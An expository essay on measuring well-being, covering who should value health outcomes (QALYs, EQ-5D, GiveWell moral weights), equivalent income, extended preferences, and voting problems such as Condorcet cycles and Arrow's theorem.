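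The vote also did not account for the size of the weights. The frequency-based weights are nearly equal, all between 0.102 and 0.118. Replacing them with equal weights would change anyone's well-being score by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two schemes would identify almost the same people as worst off, although one got 38 per cent of the vote and the other 24. Residents who care about who gets help would have little reason to prefer either. To learn which weights residents would accept, a council would have to ask them how much of one good they would give up for another, or show them whom each set of weights would count as worst off.

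## Should the people affected, the public or the funder value an outcome?

For decades, health agencies have asked people to make trade-offs like these. They have also had to decide whom to ask, because people who live with an illness often value a treatment differently from the people who pay for it.

### Trading years of life for health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service in England should fund new medicines, mainly by comparing their cost per QALY. It prefers to describe adults' health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five answers for each of these five areas, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 3,125 health states. Each state needs a score, where 1 means full health and 0 means as bad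 as being dead.

Researchers get these scores by asking people how much life they would give up for better health. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, describe the method, called time trade-off. A respondent imagines living in a health state for ten years and then dying, and compares this with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter life until the respondent can't choose between the two. Suppose this happens at seven years for a state with severe pain. Then

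10 × score = 7 × 1, so score = 0.7

A treatment that removed the pain for four years would gain 4 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.2 QALYs. If it cost £30,000, that would be £25,000 per QALY.

Some states seem worse than being dead. For these, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. If the respondent would accept x healthy years instead, then 10 + 10 × score = x. Someone who would accept only four healthy years gives the state a score of −0.6. The lowest possible score is −1.

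The method assumes that people would give up the same share of any length of life to escape poor health. But a parent who wants to see a child finish school might refuse to give up even one year out of ten, however bad the pain, so their answer would depend more on that wish than on the severity of the pain.

### The case for asking the public

NICE wants these scores to come from a representative sample of the UK population. In a foreword to a report by its Citizens Council, NICE said that its advisers have the expertise to judge the science but "no special legitimacy" to impose their own views of what society should value. It thinks the values should broadly reflect those of the population, who use the health service as patients and pay for it as taxpayers.

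The Washington Panel, an American expert group, gave a different argument in 1996, which is discussed in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017). The panel appealed to the veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fairly when they don't know which position in society they will occupy. Members of the public mostly don't know which illnesses they will get, so they have no special interest in making one condition look worse than another. A practical argument is that patients tend to compare themselves with others who have the same condition, so a 0.7 from people with arthritis may not mean the same as a 0.7 from people with asthma. A single public sample values all the states from the same starting point.

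In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 articles that argued for one side or the other. They concluded that patients are probably the more accurate source, mainly because they know what their condition is like. They dismissed the taxpayer argument as irrelevant to accuracy, because who should decide how to spend money is a separate question from how bad an illness is.

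They also doubted that patients distort their answers to get treatment. A patient who wanted a treatment to look valuable would rate their untreated health as terrible, yet patients usually rate it higher than the public does. This argument works well for treatments that improve health but less well for life-extending drugs, because a high rating for living with the illness makes each extra year look more valuable.

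### Why patients and the public disagree

Healthy people have to work from a description, and the EQ-5D describes only five kinds of problem. It leaves out much that an illness may not affect, such as friendships, so they concentrate on what has gone wrong. They also tend to imagine the change rather than the life that follows. For example, a sighted person asked about blindness may think about going blind rather than about a blind person's ordinary day.

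Patients can also read the questions differently from outsiders. Brazier and colleagues quote someone with a spinal cord injury who, when a question mentioned walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling". That person's answers would put them in a better health state than an outsider would have chosen.

Much of the remaining difference comes from adaptation, which also affects life satisfaction data. The philosopher Paul Menzel and his colleagues distinguished several kinds of adaptation to illness. A former cyclist who can no longer use her legs may become skilled at a wheelchair sport or come to care about other things. She may also lower her expectations or forget what full health made possible. An evaluator assessing how well her life is going has good reason to count her new skills. It is harder to justify giving her treatment a lower priority because she has stopped hoping for anything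 better.

Adaptation raises patients' scores for some health problems but not others. Brazier and colleagues report a study by Mann and others that compared ratings from 3,376 patients with eight different conditions and 2,997 members of the public. Problems with pain and mobility lowered the patients' ratings less than the public's, but anxiety and depression lowered them more. Large surveys of people's own health in Sweden and China found that anxiety and depression mattered most. Asking patients instead of the public would therefore change the ranking of illnesses as well as raise the average score.

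Survey methods may explain part of the gap. The people worst affected by an illness are often too unwell to answer or unwilling to, so the patients who do answer may be those coping best.

One compromise is to tell the public more about a health state before asking them to value it. In one study, people listened to recordings of patients with rheumatoid arthritis explaining how they had adapted, and then gave the condition higher scores. A panel of 15 people who discussed health states among themselves, without hearing from patients, did not significantly change their scores. Brazier and colleagues think informing the public is promising but admit that it is hard to prove that the new answers are better informed. Researchers have mostly shown that the answers move closer to those of patients, which is evidence of improvement only if the patients were right.

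### How the choice can reverse a priority

Most countries with official guidance prefer the public's values, but Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency, TLV, advised that QALY scores from people with the health condition were preferable to average estimates from a population that had the condition described to it.

*Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013) provides scores that suit this approach, based on surveys in which more than 45,000 people from the general population valued their own current health. The Swedish time trade-off scores run from 0.34 for the worst state to 0.97 for the best, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*, a study of hip replacement patients that compared several sets of scores. The UK public's scores from the 1990s, for the same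 three-answer version of the questionnaire, run from −0.594 to 1.

Suppose one programme moves people from the worst state to the best for a year, and another gives an extra year in the best state to people who would otherwise have died. Suppose also that each costs £30,000 per person.

| Programme | QALYs, UK public | Cost per QALY, UK public | QALYs, Swedish experience | Cost per QALY, Swedish experience |
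| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore health for a year | 1.594 | £18,800 | 0.63 | £47,600 |
| Extend a healthy life by a year | 1.000 | £30,000 | 0.97 | £30,900 |

Restoring health ranks first on the UK scores, while extending life ranks first on the Swedish scores. NICE (2026) uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Restoring health would cost well under that range per QALY on the UK scores and well over it on the Swedish ones, although the programme does the same thing for the same people.

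Using patients' values doesn't always help patients. If patients rate life with an illness highly, extending their lives looks more worthwhile but curing them looks less so. An extra year in the worst state counts as a loss of 0.594 QALYs on the UK scores and a gain of 0.34 on the Swedish scores. People with severe disabilities have reason to object to the UK figure, and people waiting for a cure have reason to object to the Swedish one.

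These two sets of scores also differ in ways unrelated to experience, such as the country and how the researchers collected the data. The Swedish score for the worst state is also uncertain, because only about 0.1 per cent of the Swedish respondents, around 50 people, reported the most severe mobility problems. The respondents were in only 148 of the 243 possible states, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate scores for the rest. Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, have since interviewed 785 members of the Swedish public about described states, so Swedish evaluators can now compare the two approaches within one country.

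Sweden has also been changing its rules. TLV's *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025) proposed repealing the agency's old advice on economic evaluations and moving the criteria into new guidelines and a handbook for companies. The new guidelines have applied since 1 October 2026, and Quantify Research (2026), a consultancy, says they largely reflect existing practice.

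### A new set of public values in Britain

The public's values depend on when researchers collect them. Until 2026, NICE used scores from interviews in the 1990s. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) replaced them with scores from interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023. Each person valued ten of 102 health states, and a model used their answers to estimate scores for all 3,125. The worst state now scores −0.567, close to the old figure, but anxiety or depression and problems with usual activities now count for relatively more.

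NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new scores, as Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports for the ABPI, the trade body of the British pharmaceutical industry. The effects could be large. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes a test on 39 past decisions:

- For cancer medicines, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12 per cent.
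- For medicines that help people with other conditions live longer, it fell by a median of 9 per cent, though some medicines did worse.
- For medicines that improve life with other conditions without extending it, such as those for migraine and ulcerative colitis, it rose by a median of 59 per cent.

A medicine in the last group that used to cost £25,000 per QALY would now cost almost £40,000, which is above NICE's range. *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Nevega Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026), which reports the test, found that the new scores are higher, especially for severe states. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, adds that they fall in a narrower range. Treatments that relieve a moderate illness therefore gain fewer QALYs, while those that extend life with one gain more for each extra year. The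 Swedish comparison showed the same shift, but here both sets of scores came from the public.

NICE argues that the new scores are more accurate, and acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. The old interviews were out of date. But OHE warns that the new questionnaire and interview method may account for some of the change, so the 59 per cent fall for migraine doesn't show an equal fall in how much the British public cares about it.

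### From expert panels to population surveys

Respondents consider their own lives in a time trade-off and other people's lives in a person trade-off. In a person trade-off, they might choose between curing 10 people in one health state and helping 100 in another, and the interviewer changes the numbers until the two options seem equally worthwhile (Rodriguez Takeuchi, 2014, *Incorporating people's values in development*).

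The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury, originally used this method with a panel of health professionals who met in Geneva in 1995. The study assigns each condition a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Critics asked why a few professionals should decide how bad blindness was for everyone else.

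For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed members of the public, including 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and another 16,328 online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. The more respondents agreed, the further apart in severity the researchers took the two conditions to be. Some online respondents also compared programmes that prevented deaths with programmes that prevented illness, which let the researchers place all 220 health states on the scale from 0 to 1.

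Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The researchers took this as strong evidence that people in different cultures largely agree about the severity of health problems.

The health economist Erik Nord replied in 2013 that the meaning of the new weights was unclear and that the study overstated international agreement. Both criticisms are reasonable. A correlation shows whether two groups ranked and spaced conditions similarly, but it would be a perfect 1 even if every weight in one country were half the weight in another. The researchers also compared each survey with a pool that included it, which tends to raise the correlation. The meaning of the weights is unclear because a healthier person isn't necessarily better off. A deaf person may count as less healthy than a lonely person but have a better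 life. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to 0.195, which may show that the public disagreed with the experts, or only that the two groups answered different questions.

The researchers' 2013 edition added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, covered 235 health states and reworded some descriptions. The weight for complete hearing loss rose more than sixfold, from 0.033 to 0.215, after the new description spelled out the effects on communication. Even with more than 60,000 contributors by then, a weight could still depend heavily on wording. Most respondents did not have the conditions they were judging, so these surveys replaced experts' judgments with the public's rather than patients'.

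### Donors, recipients and staff

In foreign aid, the people who pay and the people who benefit are almost entirely different. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has to compare programmes that prevent children's deaths with programmes that raise poor families' incomes. It gives each outcome a "moral weight", which is how many times as valuable that outcome is as doubling one person's consumption for one year.

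GiveWell's staff originally supplied these weights. To learn what likely recipients thought, GiveWell funded a 2019 survey in which the research organisation IDinsight interviewed about 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana. Respondents said what they would pay to reduce a risk of death, and chose between programmes that saved lives and programmes that gave cash. They valued saving lives more, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell had. They also put more value on saving children under five, relative to older people.

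The survey is good evidence of the direction in which GiveWell's weights differed from recipients' values, but weaker evidence of by how much. Small risks of death are hard to think about, and what very poor people say they would pay depends on how little they have. Some respondents also kept choosing to save a life no matter how much cash the alternative offered, which is an understandable answer but one that no finite trade-off rate can represent.

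In its 2020 update, GiveWell gave 60 per cent of the weight to its donors' views, 30 per cent to the survey in Kenya and Ghana, and 10 per cent to its staff's views. A survey cannot determine how much weight each group should get. Someone who thinks recipients should decide what counts as helping them would give them far more than 30 per cent.

The method of averaging matters as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donors think averting a death is worth 50 doublings of consumption, recipients 200 and staff 80. With GiveWell's shares, the average is

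0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.1 × 80 = 98

The result changes if everything is measured in deaths averted instead. A doubling is worth 1/50 of a death averted to donors, 1/200 to recipients and 1/80 to staff. The average is 0.01475, which makes averting a death worth about 68 doublings. If averting a death costs as much as 85 doublings, the first average favours saving lives and the second favours cash, although each group's values are unchanged. A geometric average avoids this problem because it gives about 79 doublings per death averted in either unit.

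### What gives someone a claim to be counted

Patients can claim to know better than anyone what their illness is like, but valuing it means comparing it with something else. In a time trade-off, they have to imagine full health, and someone who has had lung disease for 20 years may find that as hard as a healthy person finds imagining lung disease. People who have recovered have known both, but Helgesson and colleagues quote research showing that people's memories of their past health depend heavily on how they feel now. The problem is worse for GiveWell, because no one can report from experience what a child loses by dying.

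Taxpayers and donors have a claim because they pay. They can reasonably refuse to fund something, but paying for a treatment doesn't tell them how much it helps. If paying decided how outcomes are valued, the people with the most money would have the most say over what counts as a good life for the poor. A donor is entitled to prefer saving lives to handing out cash, but that preference isn't a measure of what people in Ghana need.

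Impartiality is a better reason for asking the public, but the interviews don't achieve it. Behind a veil of ignorance, people would know what every illness was like but not who they were. Respondents in a valuation survey are in nearly the opposite position, because they know they are mostly healthy and know little about the illnesses. They may also be prejudiced against disabled people. The Washington Panel asked for "fully informed members of the community", and informing them would take a lot of help from patients.

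Finally, a public health service should answer to the public. This is probably the strongest claim in a democracy, but the surveys don't satisfy it, because respondents say how many years they would give up for their own health, not what the health service should do for others. OHE notes that when researchers ask what the service should do for patients at the end of life, many people would rather improve patients' quality of life than extend their lives, whereas the new UK scores tend to favour extending life. The democratic claim is also harder to apply across borders, since Kenyans have no vote over what American donors do, even when the donations are meant for them.

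The QALY makes it hard to let patients judge how bad an illness is while the public decides which patients should come first, because every score already fixes how much relieving an illness is worth compared with preventing a death. Brazier and colleagues consider giving decision makers two sets of results, one with each group's values, but prefer a single set. Two sets would need two cost thresholds, and an agency would struggle to defend its choice in court when the results conflicted. This is a serious problem for NICE, which has to treat hundreds of medicines consistently. A town council or a charity with a few large grants to make could more easily calculate both, and would sometimes find that the same project wins either way.

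## Can each person be judged by their own values?

Patients, taxpayers and donors all have some claim to set the weights, but whoever sets them will judge some people by priorities they don't share. An evaluator could avoid this by judging each person by that person's own weights. If one tenant gives living conditions a weight of 0.15 and her neighbour gives them 0.5, the evaluator would use 0.15 for the tenant and 0.5 for the neighbour.

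In *Well-being measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) defend this idea by appealing to autonomy. If Philippe prefers his present life to the one he would have under a new policy, but a planner gives the second life a higher score, the planner has replaced his judgment about his own life with hers. The planner would do the same if Philippe and Stacey had identical preferences and agreed that his life was better than Stacey's, but the planner ranked Stacey's higher.

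Philippe and Stacey are an easy case because they agree. To find out who most needs help, an evaluator also has to compare people who want different things from life.

### Having more of everything without being better off

According to the dominance principle, a person who has more of every good than someone else is better off. This principle conflicts with judging people by their own values, even though it looks like the safest judgment an evaluator can make because it doesn't require weighting the goods.

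Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on income, and Bob does the reverse. Bob starts with more of both goods, and then their lives change.

| | Health | Income | Score by the person's own weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Bob before | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Ann after | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5 |
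| Bob after | 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.6 |

By their own weights, Ann and Bob are each exactly as well off after the change as before. By the dominance principle, Bob was better off than Ann before the change, and Ann is better off than Bob after it. These judgments can't all be true, because if Bob was better off than Ann and neither's well-being has changed, he must still be better off than she is.

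The contradiction arises because Ann and Bob value health differently relative to income. Ann wants four units of income for each unit of health she loses, while Bob wants only a quarter of a unit. When both give up some health, Ann gets enough income in return to end up with more of both goods than Bob. This doesn't depend on comparing Ann's 0.5 with Bob's 0.6, since each score is used only to compare a person's new life with their old one. Fleurbaey (2008) points out in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* that, under mild assumptions, lives like these exist whenever two people's preferences differ.

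Ranking people with Sen's range of weights, as the town ranked its projects, doesn't help. Brun and Tungodden's *The indexing impasse* (1998), later published as *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (2004), showed that unless everyone has identical preferences, Sen's approach conflicts with the Pareto principle, the rule that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it. Ann and Bob show the problem, because Bob leads at every possible weight before the change and Ann leads at every possible weight after it. The town avoided this conflict only because it compared projects for one typical resident rather than comparing residents with each other.

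*The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) proves a similar result about whole societies. Suppose one policy gives Ann 0.3 health and 0.9 income, and gives Bob 0.9 health and 0.3 income. Another gives Ann 0.8 health and 0.2 income, and Bob the reverse. The first policy provides more of both goods in total, and each of its two lives contains more of both than one of the lives under the second. But it gives each person the life that suits the other, so by their own weights both score 0.42 under the first policy and 0.68 under the second. An evaluator who considers only the amounts of health and income in each life, and not who lives it, would choose the first policy even though both people prefer the second.

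### Which principle should give way?

Fleurbaey would give up dominance because he thinks respecting people's preferences about their own lives matters more than following their opinions about who is better off than whom.

In an example from Tungodden and Vallentyne's *Liberal Resourcism*, one person has 100 oranges and one apple, and another has 99 oranges and no apples. The first cares almost only about apples and the second almost only about oranges. The first has more of both, but it seems wrong to call her better off, because she has hardly any of what she wants. So dominance, the principle that a person with more of every good is better off, isn't as neutral as it looks. In this case it favours the orange lover's view of what matters.

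The example works less well for health. Someone who counts health as an objective good would deny that Bob is still as well off after his health falls from 0.6 to 0.3. They would keep dominance and reject the claim that Bob's own weights determine how well his life is going. The conflict is a problem for the many evaluators who accept both principles.

The scores in the last column of the table cannot replace dominance, because the ranking they give depends on the scale used for income. Bob scores 0.6 and Ann 0.5 both before and after the change, which suggests that Bob is better off throughout. But suppose the analysts measure income against a benchmark twice as high, so that both incomes in the original situation halve. Keeping each person's priorities the same requires changing Ann's weights to 2/3 on health and 1/3 on income, and Bob's to 1/9 and 8/9. Ann now scores 0.42 and Bob 0.33,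 although neither their lives nor their values have changed.

The reason is that when weights add up to one, a person's score is the level *k* at which having *k* of every good would be as good for them as their actual life. The evaluator is comparing Ann and Bob at imaginary lives in which health and income have the same score, and changing the scale changes which lives those are. Anyone who compares people by their own weights needs some set of imaginary lives like this, and it is better to choose the set deliberately than to let the scale determine it.

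### Equivalent income

The equivalent income approach does this by holding everything except income at a fixed reference level. Suppose a person has income *y* and an amount *b* of each other good, and the evaluator chooses reference levels *b̃*. The person's equivalent income *y\** is the income that makes

(*y\**, *b̃*) exactly as good as (*y*, *b*)

by that person's own preferences. It equals their actual income minus what they would pay to move from *b* to *b̃*.

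Suppose a carer earns £30,000 a year and has a bad back, and would give up £12,000 a year to be healthy. Her equivalent income is £18,000. A tenant earns £25,000 and has a slightly worse back, but would give up only £4,000, so his equivalent income is £21,000. The tenant counts as better off, despite having less income and worse health, because his back bothers him less.

The approach only partly gives up dominance. If the carer and the tenant were both healthy, the one with more income would count as better off. Fleurbaey shows that any method that respects individual preferences can keep dominance only along a single path of this kind, where one of any two lives has more of everything than the other.

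The main objection is that someone has to choose the reference level, and the choice can decide who is worse off. These are Ann's and Bob's equivalent incomes, which are the same before and after their lives change:

| Reference level of health | Ann's equivalent income | Bob's equivalent income | Better off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.65 | Ann |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | Bob |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Bob |

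The ranking switches at a reference level of about 0.47. Above 0.625, Ann would give up her whole income and still come out ahead, so no equivalent income exists for her. Fleurbaey rules this out by assuming that life with no income is equally miserable whatever else a person has. Fixed trade-off rates like Ann's violate that assumption. A geometric average satisfies it and, with the same weights and a reference of perfect health, gives Ann an equivalent income of 0.03 and Bob one of 0.53 for their original lives.

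Fleurbaey accepts that the reference level is a value choice but denies that it must be arbitrary. The method ranks people at the reference level by income alone, so he suggests choosing a level where that seems reasonable. For health, he chooses good health. When economists compare the incomes of healthy people, nobody proposes adjusting for how much each person enjoys being healthy. If the reference were poor health, the method would make that adjustment, so if two healthy people had the same income, the one who cared more about health would count as better off.

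Principles of fairness can also determine the reference. Fleurbaey describes work with François Maniquet on people who earn different wages and differ in how much they value leisure. They started from the principle that if everyone could earn the same wage, letting people work as much as they liked would be at least as good as any other arrangement, and this led them to a particular way of comparing people. Someone who rejects the principle can also reject the comparison, and will know what they disagree with.

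This reply works well for health but less well for social connections. Fleurbaey suggests "some middle level" as the reference for social connections and admits that it is hard to define. A middle level seems to fail his own test, because it isn't obvious that a sociable person and a loner with the same income and the same moderate number of friends are equally well off. Adler and Decancq mention using each person's own ideal level as the reference, which would work better here. But then someone who wanted an enormous circle of friends would count as badly off for having an ordinary one.

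Equivalent income also leaves out how people feel, unless feelings are on the list of goods. Without them, two people with the same preferences and circumstances get the same equivalent income even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey would add mood to the list and let people decide how much it matters to them.

A more technical objection is that using equivalent incomes to evaluate outcomes can favour transfers from poorer to richer people. Fleurbaey gives an example with two people in fair health, whose incomes are 100 and 200 and whose equivalent incomes are 80 and 150. Moving 10 from the poorer person to the richer one changes their equivalent incomes to 75 and 190. The total rises from 230 to 265, so an evaluator who added them up would approve the transfer. Only a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst off can always avoid this problem. Fleurbaey thinks bad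 cases will be rare if the evaluator cares enough about inequality. His example also requires the richer person's willingness to pay for good health to fall from 50 to 20 when their income rises by 10, which would be surprising.

To use the method, an evaluator also has to find out what people would pay. One way is to estimate it from life satisfaction. If

Satisfaction = a + b × ln(income) + c × health

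then setting satisfaction in the actual life equal to satisfaction in the reference life gives

ln *y\** = ln *y* − (c / b) × (reference health − actual health)

If c is twice b, a person with £20,000 whose health is 0.25 below the reference has an equivalent income of about £12,100. The constant a drops out, so general cheerfulness doesn't affect the result. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* applied this method to Russian satisfaction data from 1995 to 2003, and found that the groups worst off by equivalent income differed from those worst off by spending or by satisfaction.

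The coefficients b and c are averages for everyone in the regression or in a subgroup. Benjamin and colleagues found that values vary much more between individuals than between demographic groups, so estimates for each group would miss most of the differences that equivalent income is supposed to account for. Judging each person by their own values would therefore require asking each person about them.

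### Would you rather be Ann or Bob?

The economist John Harsanyi tried to compare people without choosing a reference level. He used what philosophers call extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different one. You might prefer being Ann, who has poor health, a high income and a love of sport, to being Bob, who has worse health but doesn't care about it. If everyone had the same extended preferences, the evaluator could adopt them.

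Harsanyi thought everyone would share them, because the same general laws determine how biology and upbringing shape what satisfies each of us. Tungodden and Vallentyne accept that such laws exist but reply that they explain why people value things differently and do not remove the differences. The same reply seems to work against Harsanyi. An ambitious person and an easy-going one could agree on everything that made Ann and Bob who they are and still disagree about whose life they would rather have.

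If extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) begins with a cautious rule proposed by Adler, on which one life is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences agree. This lets a single dissenter block any ranking. If one rational and fully informed person thinks education is bad for people, a life with more education no longer counts as better than an otherwise identical life with less. In a country of any size, almost no two lives could be compared. Greaves and Lederman think a theory of well-being must at least rank Queen Victoria as better off than an average Roman slave.

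They then prove that many other rules have the same problem. Their theorem is related to Arrow's, but it allows some lives to be incomparable. Its main conditions are:

- If everyone would rather have life X than life Y, then X is better.
- If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.
- The ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two lives, and not on what they think of any other life.
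- The rule treats people alike. It can give Ann's opinion extra weight when comparing lives as Ann, as long as it does the same for Bob and lives as Bob.
- People's preferences over a large set of lives could differ in almost any way.

Any rule that meets these conditions gives every person a veto over every ranking in that set. Greaves and Lederman call such rules "spineless". Using gambles to measure how strongly people prefer one life to another doesn't remove this veto as long as the third condition holds.

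Greaves and Lederman recommend dropping that condition, since they know of no good argument for it here. Equivalent income breaks a similar condition, because comparing two actual lives means finding another life just as good as each of them. Greaves and Lederman think the Kemeny-Young rule is worth exploring. It chooses the ranking that disagrees with people's own rankings on the fewest pairs in total. If 99 people would rather be Victoria and one would rather be the slave, Victoria ranks higher. Decancq and colleagues used the same idea for their simulated vote on weights in Flanders. The rule would need adapting because it doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one life to another. Greaves and Lederman don't claim to have a finished version.

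Even a finished version would lose part of the appeal of individual weights. If most residents share Bob's priorities, they would see Ann's move to worse health and a higher income as a rise from 0.5 to 0.8, while she would see no gain. Giving Ann's opinion extra weight could preserve her judgment of her own change, but comparisons between Ann and Bob would still depend on everyone else's opinions.

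Extended preferences don't remove the conflict with dominance either. If everyone agreed that having more of every good is better, whoever you are, the first condition would make dominance true of well-being, and the rule could no longer respect each person's ranking of their own lives. Greaves and Lederman have other doubts about the whole approach, including whether preferences about being someone else make sense on close inspection.

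### Keeping dominance and accepting some paternalism

The remaining option is to use the same weights for everyone. A person with more of every good then always scores higher, and the evaluator needs no information about individual preferences. Decancq and colleagues saw this as a choice between two attractive principles. They used common weights in Flanders, after exploring the other approach in earlier work.

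Using common weights misrepresents how people see changes in their own lives. With equal weights, Ann's score rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and Bob's falls from 0.6 to 0.49, though neither thinks their life has become better or worse. No other common weight would fix this, because Ann's score stays the same only with a weight of 0.8 on health, and Bob's only with a weight of 0.2. A council using equal weights might compensate Bob for a loss he doesn't feel, leaving less money for residents who do feel worse off.

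Tungodden and Vallentyne suggest avoiding both problems by ranking two people only if their values have the same structure. Suppose one person would swap two apples for an orange and another would swap two oranges for an apple. The first person is then as well off with two apples and one orange as the second is with one apple and two oranges. Ann's and Bob's values mirror each other in this way, and the rule would rank Bob higher if health, like income, had no upper limit. But the method can't treat two goods as counterparts when only one of them has a limit. Since few pairs of people match this closely, the evaluator would also have to leave most people unranked.

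Despite their result, Fleurbaey and Trannoy think it still makes sense to compare people only by what they have in two situations. The first is when nobody knows what people prefer. Many countries have no market for postgraduate education, for instance, so we can't infer from purchases how much people value it. The second is when using people's preferences would be wrong. A black market in kidneys gives some information about how much money poor people would accept for a kidney, but few of us would want to include that price in a measure of their well-being.

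### Misinformed preferences and preferences shaped by deprivation

The kidney example raises a problem for anyone who wants to respect people's values, because some preferences seem to deserve less respect than others. Adler and Decancq would "launder" preferences before using them. They would consider what people would want if well informed and consistent, and they allow for removing ethically unacceptable preferences, such as sadistic ones. Fleurbaey similarly favors the "deeper" preferences people would have with enough information and time to think, which may differ from both their survey answers and their choices.

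Correcting a factual mistake can change the evaluation. Suppose Bob gives health a weight of only 0.2 because he wrongly believes that his high blood pressure is harmless, and would raise the weight to 0.5 if he knew the risks. By his informed weights, the change in his life lowers his score from 0.6 to 0.49, so he was wrong to think he was as well off as before. Counting this as a loss doesn't seem disrespectful, because Bob would agree if he knew the facts.

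The evaluator usually can't tell everyone the facts and ask them again, so in practice laundering means guessing what people would say if they knew the facts. An official who thinks health matters more than income can easily decide that anyone who disagrees must be misinformed. One safeguard is to give some residents the relevant information and ask them again. If Bob knows all about blood pressure and still chooses the money, the evaluator has no factual mistake to correct, and overruling him would be paternalism even if the evaluator called it laundering.

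Deprivation is harder to deal with because it needn't involve a mistake. Suppose the woman who never went to school has an income of £1,000 a year and, even knowing what schooling would do for her, would give up only £20 of it for schooling. Her neighbour has the same income and also missed school, but would give up £300. With schooling as the reference, her equivalent income is £980 and his is £700, so an evaluator who gives priority to the worst off would help him first. Raising the reference level wouldn't necessarily help the woman, because the method counts her lack of education only as far as she would pay to change it.

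That may be right if she values other things after real thought, but it looks wrong if she stopped wanting an education because she could never have had one. Her weights were supposed to count because they express her own judgment about how to live, and that reason is weaker if she formed her judgment when no other life was open to her. Her answers alone can't show which is true, but an evaluator could look at what women from similar families choose once a school opens nearby. Until there is such evidence, a minimum level of education for everyone may be easier to defend than her £20, even though it means judging her life partly by values she doesn't hold.

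## How should gains to some groups be set against losses to others?

An evaluator who has scored each resident's life, using common weights or the resident's own, still has to choose between projects that help different people. The most familiar method is a vote, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a tenant gains more than a nurse loses.

### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose the council adds a bus service to the clinic and the community centre, and gives each stakeholder group one vote.

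| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants | Centre | Clinic | Bus |
| Health workers | Clinic | Bus | Centre |
| Carers | Bus | Centre | Clinic |

Tenants and carers prefer the centre to the clinic, and tenants and health workers prefer the clinic to the bus. We would then expect a majority to prefer the centre to the bus, but health workers and carers prefer the bus. Whichever option the council picks, two of the three groups would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

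The winner then depends on the order of the votes. If the council first votes between the clinic and the centre, and then between the winner and the bus, the bus wins. If it starts with the clinic and the bus, the centre wins, and if it starts with the bus and the centre, the clinic wins. A chair who knows the three rankings can get any of these results by choosing the order.

This could not have happened while the groups disagreed only about the weight on living conditions. With the ordinary average, one project's lead over another is linear in that weight, so it changes sign at most once. The carers' weight of 0.35 lies between the other two, so they would always be on the winning side, and their own ranking has no cycles. The bus makes a cycle possible because it provides a third good, getting around, and a single weight can't describe the trade-offs among three goods.

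### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could reliably turn people's rankings into one overall ranking. He set five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. Social ordering: the result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
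4. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

Most familiar voting methods for three or more options violate independence. In the Borda count, for example, each group gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. With the rankings above, all three projects tie on six points. Suppose the tenants then move the clinic below the bus. The bus gets seven points, the centre six and the clinic five, so the bus beats the centre even though every group still ranks those two as it did before.

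That may not be a fault. The tenants ranked the clinic between the centre and the bus, which is weak evidence that they liked the centre much more than the bus. It is weak because the gap in points depends on which other projects happen to be on the list.

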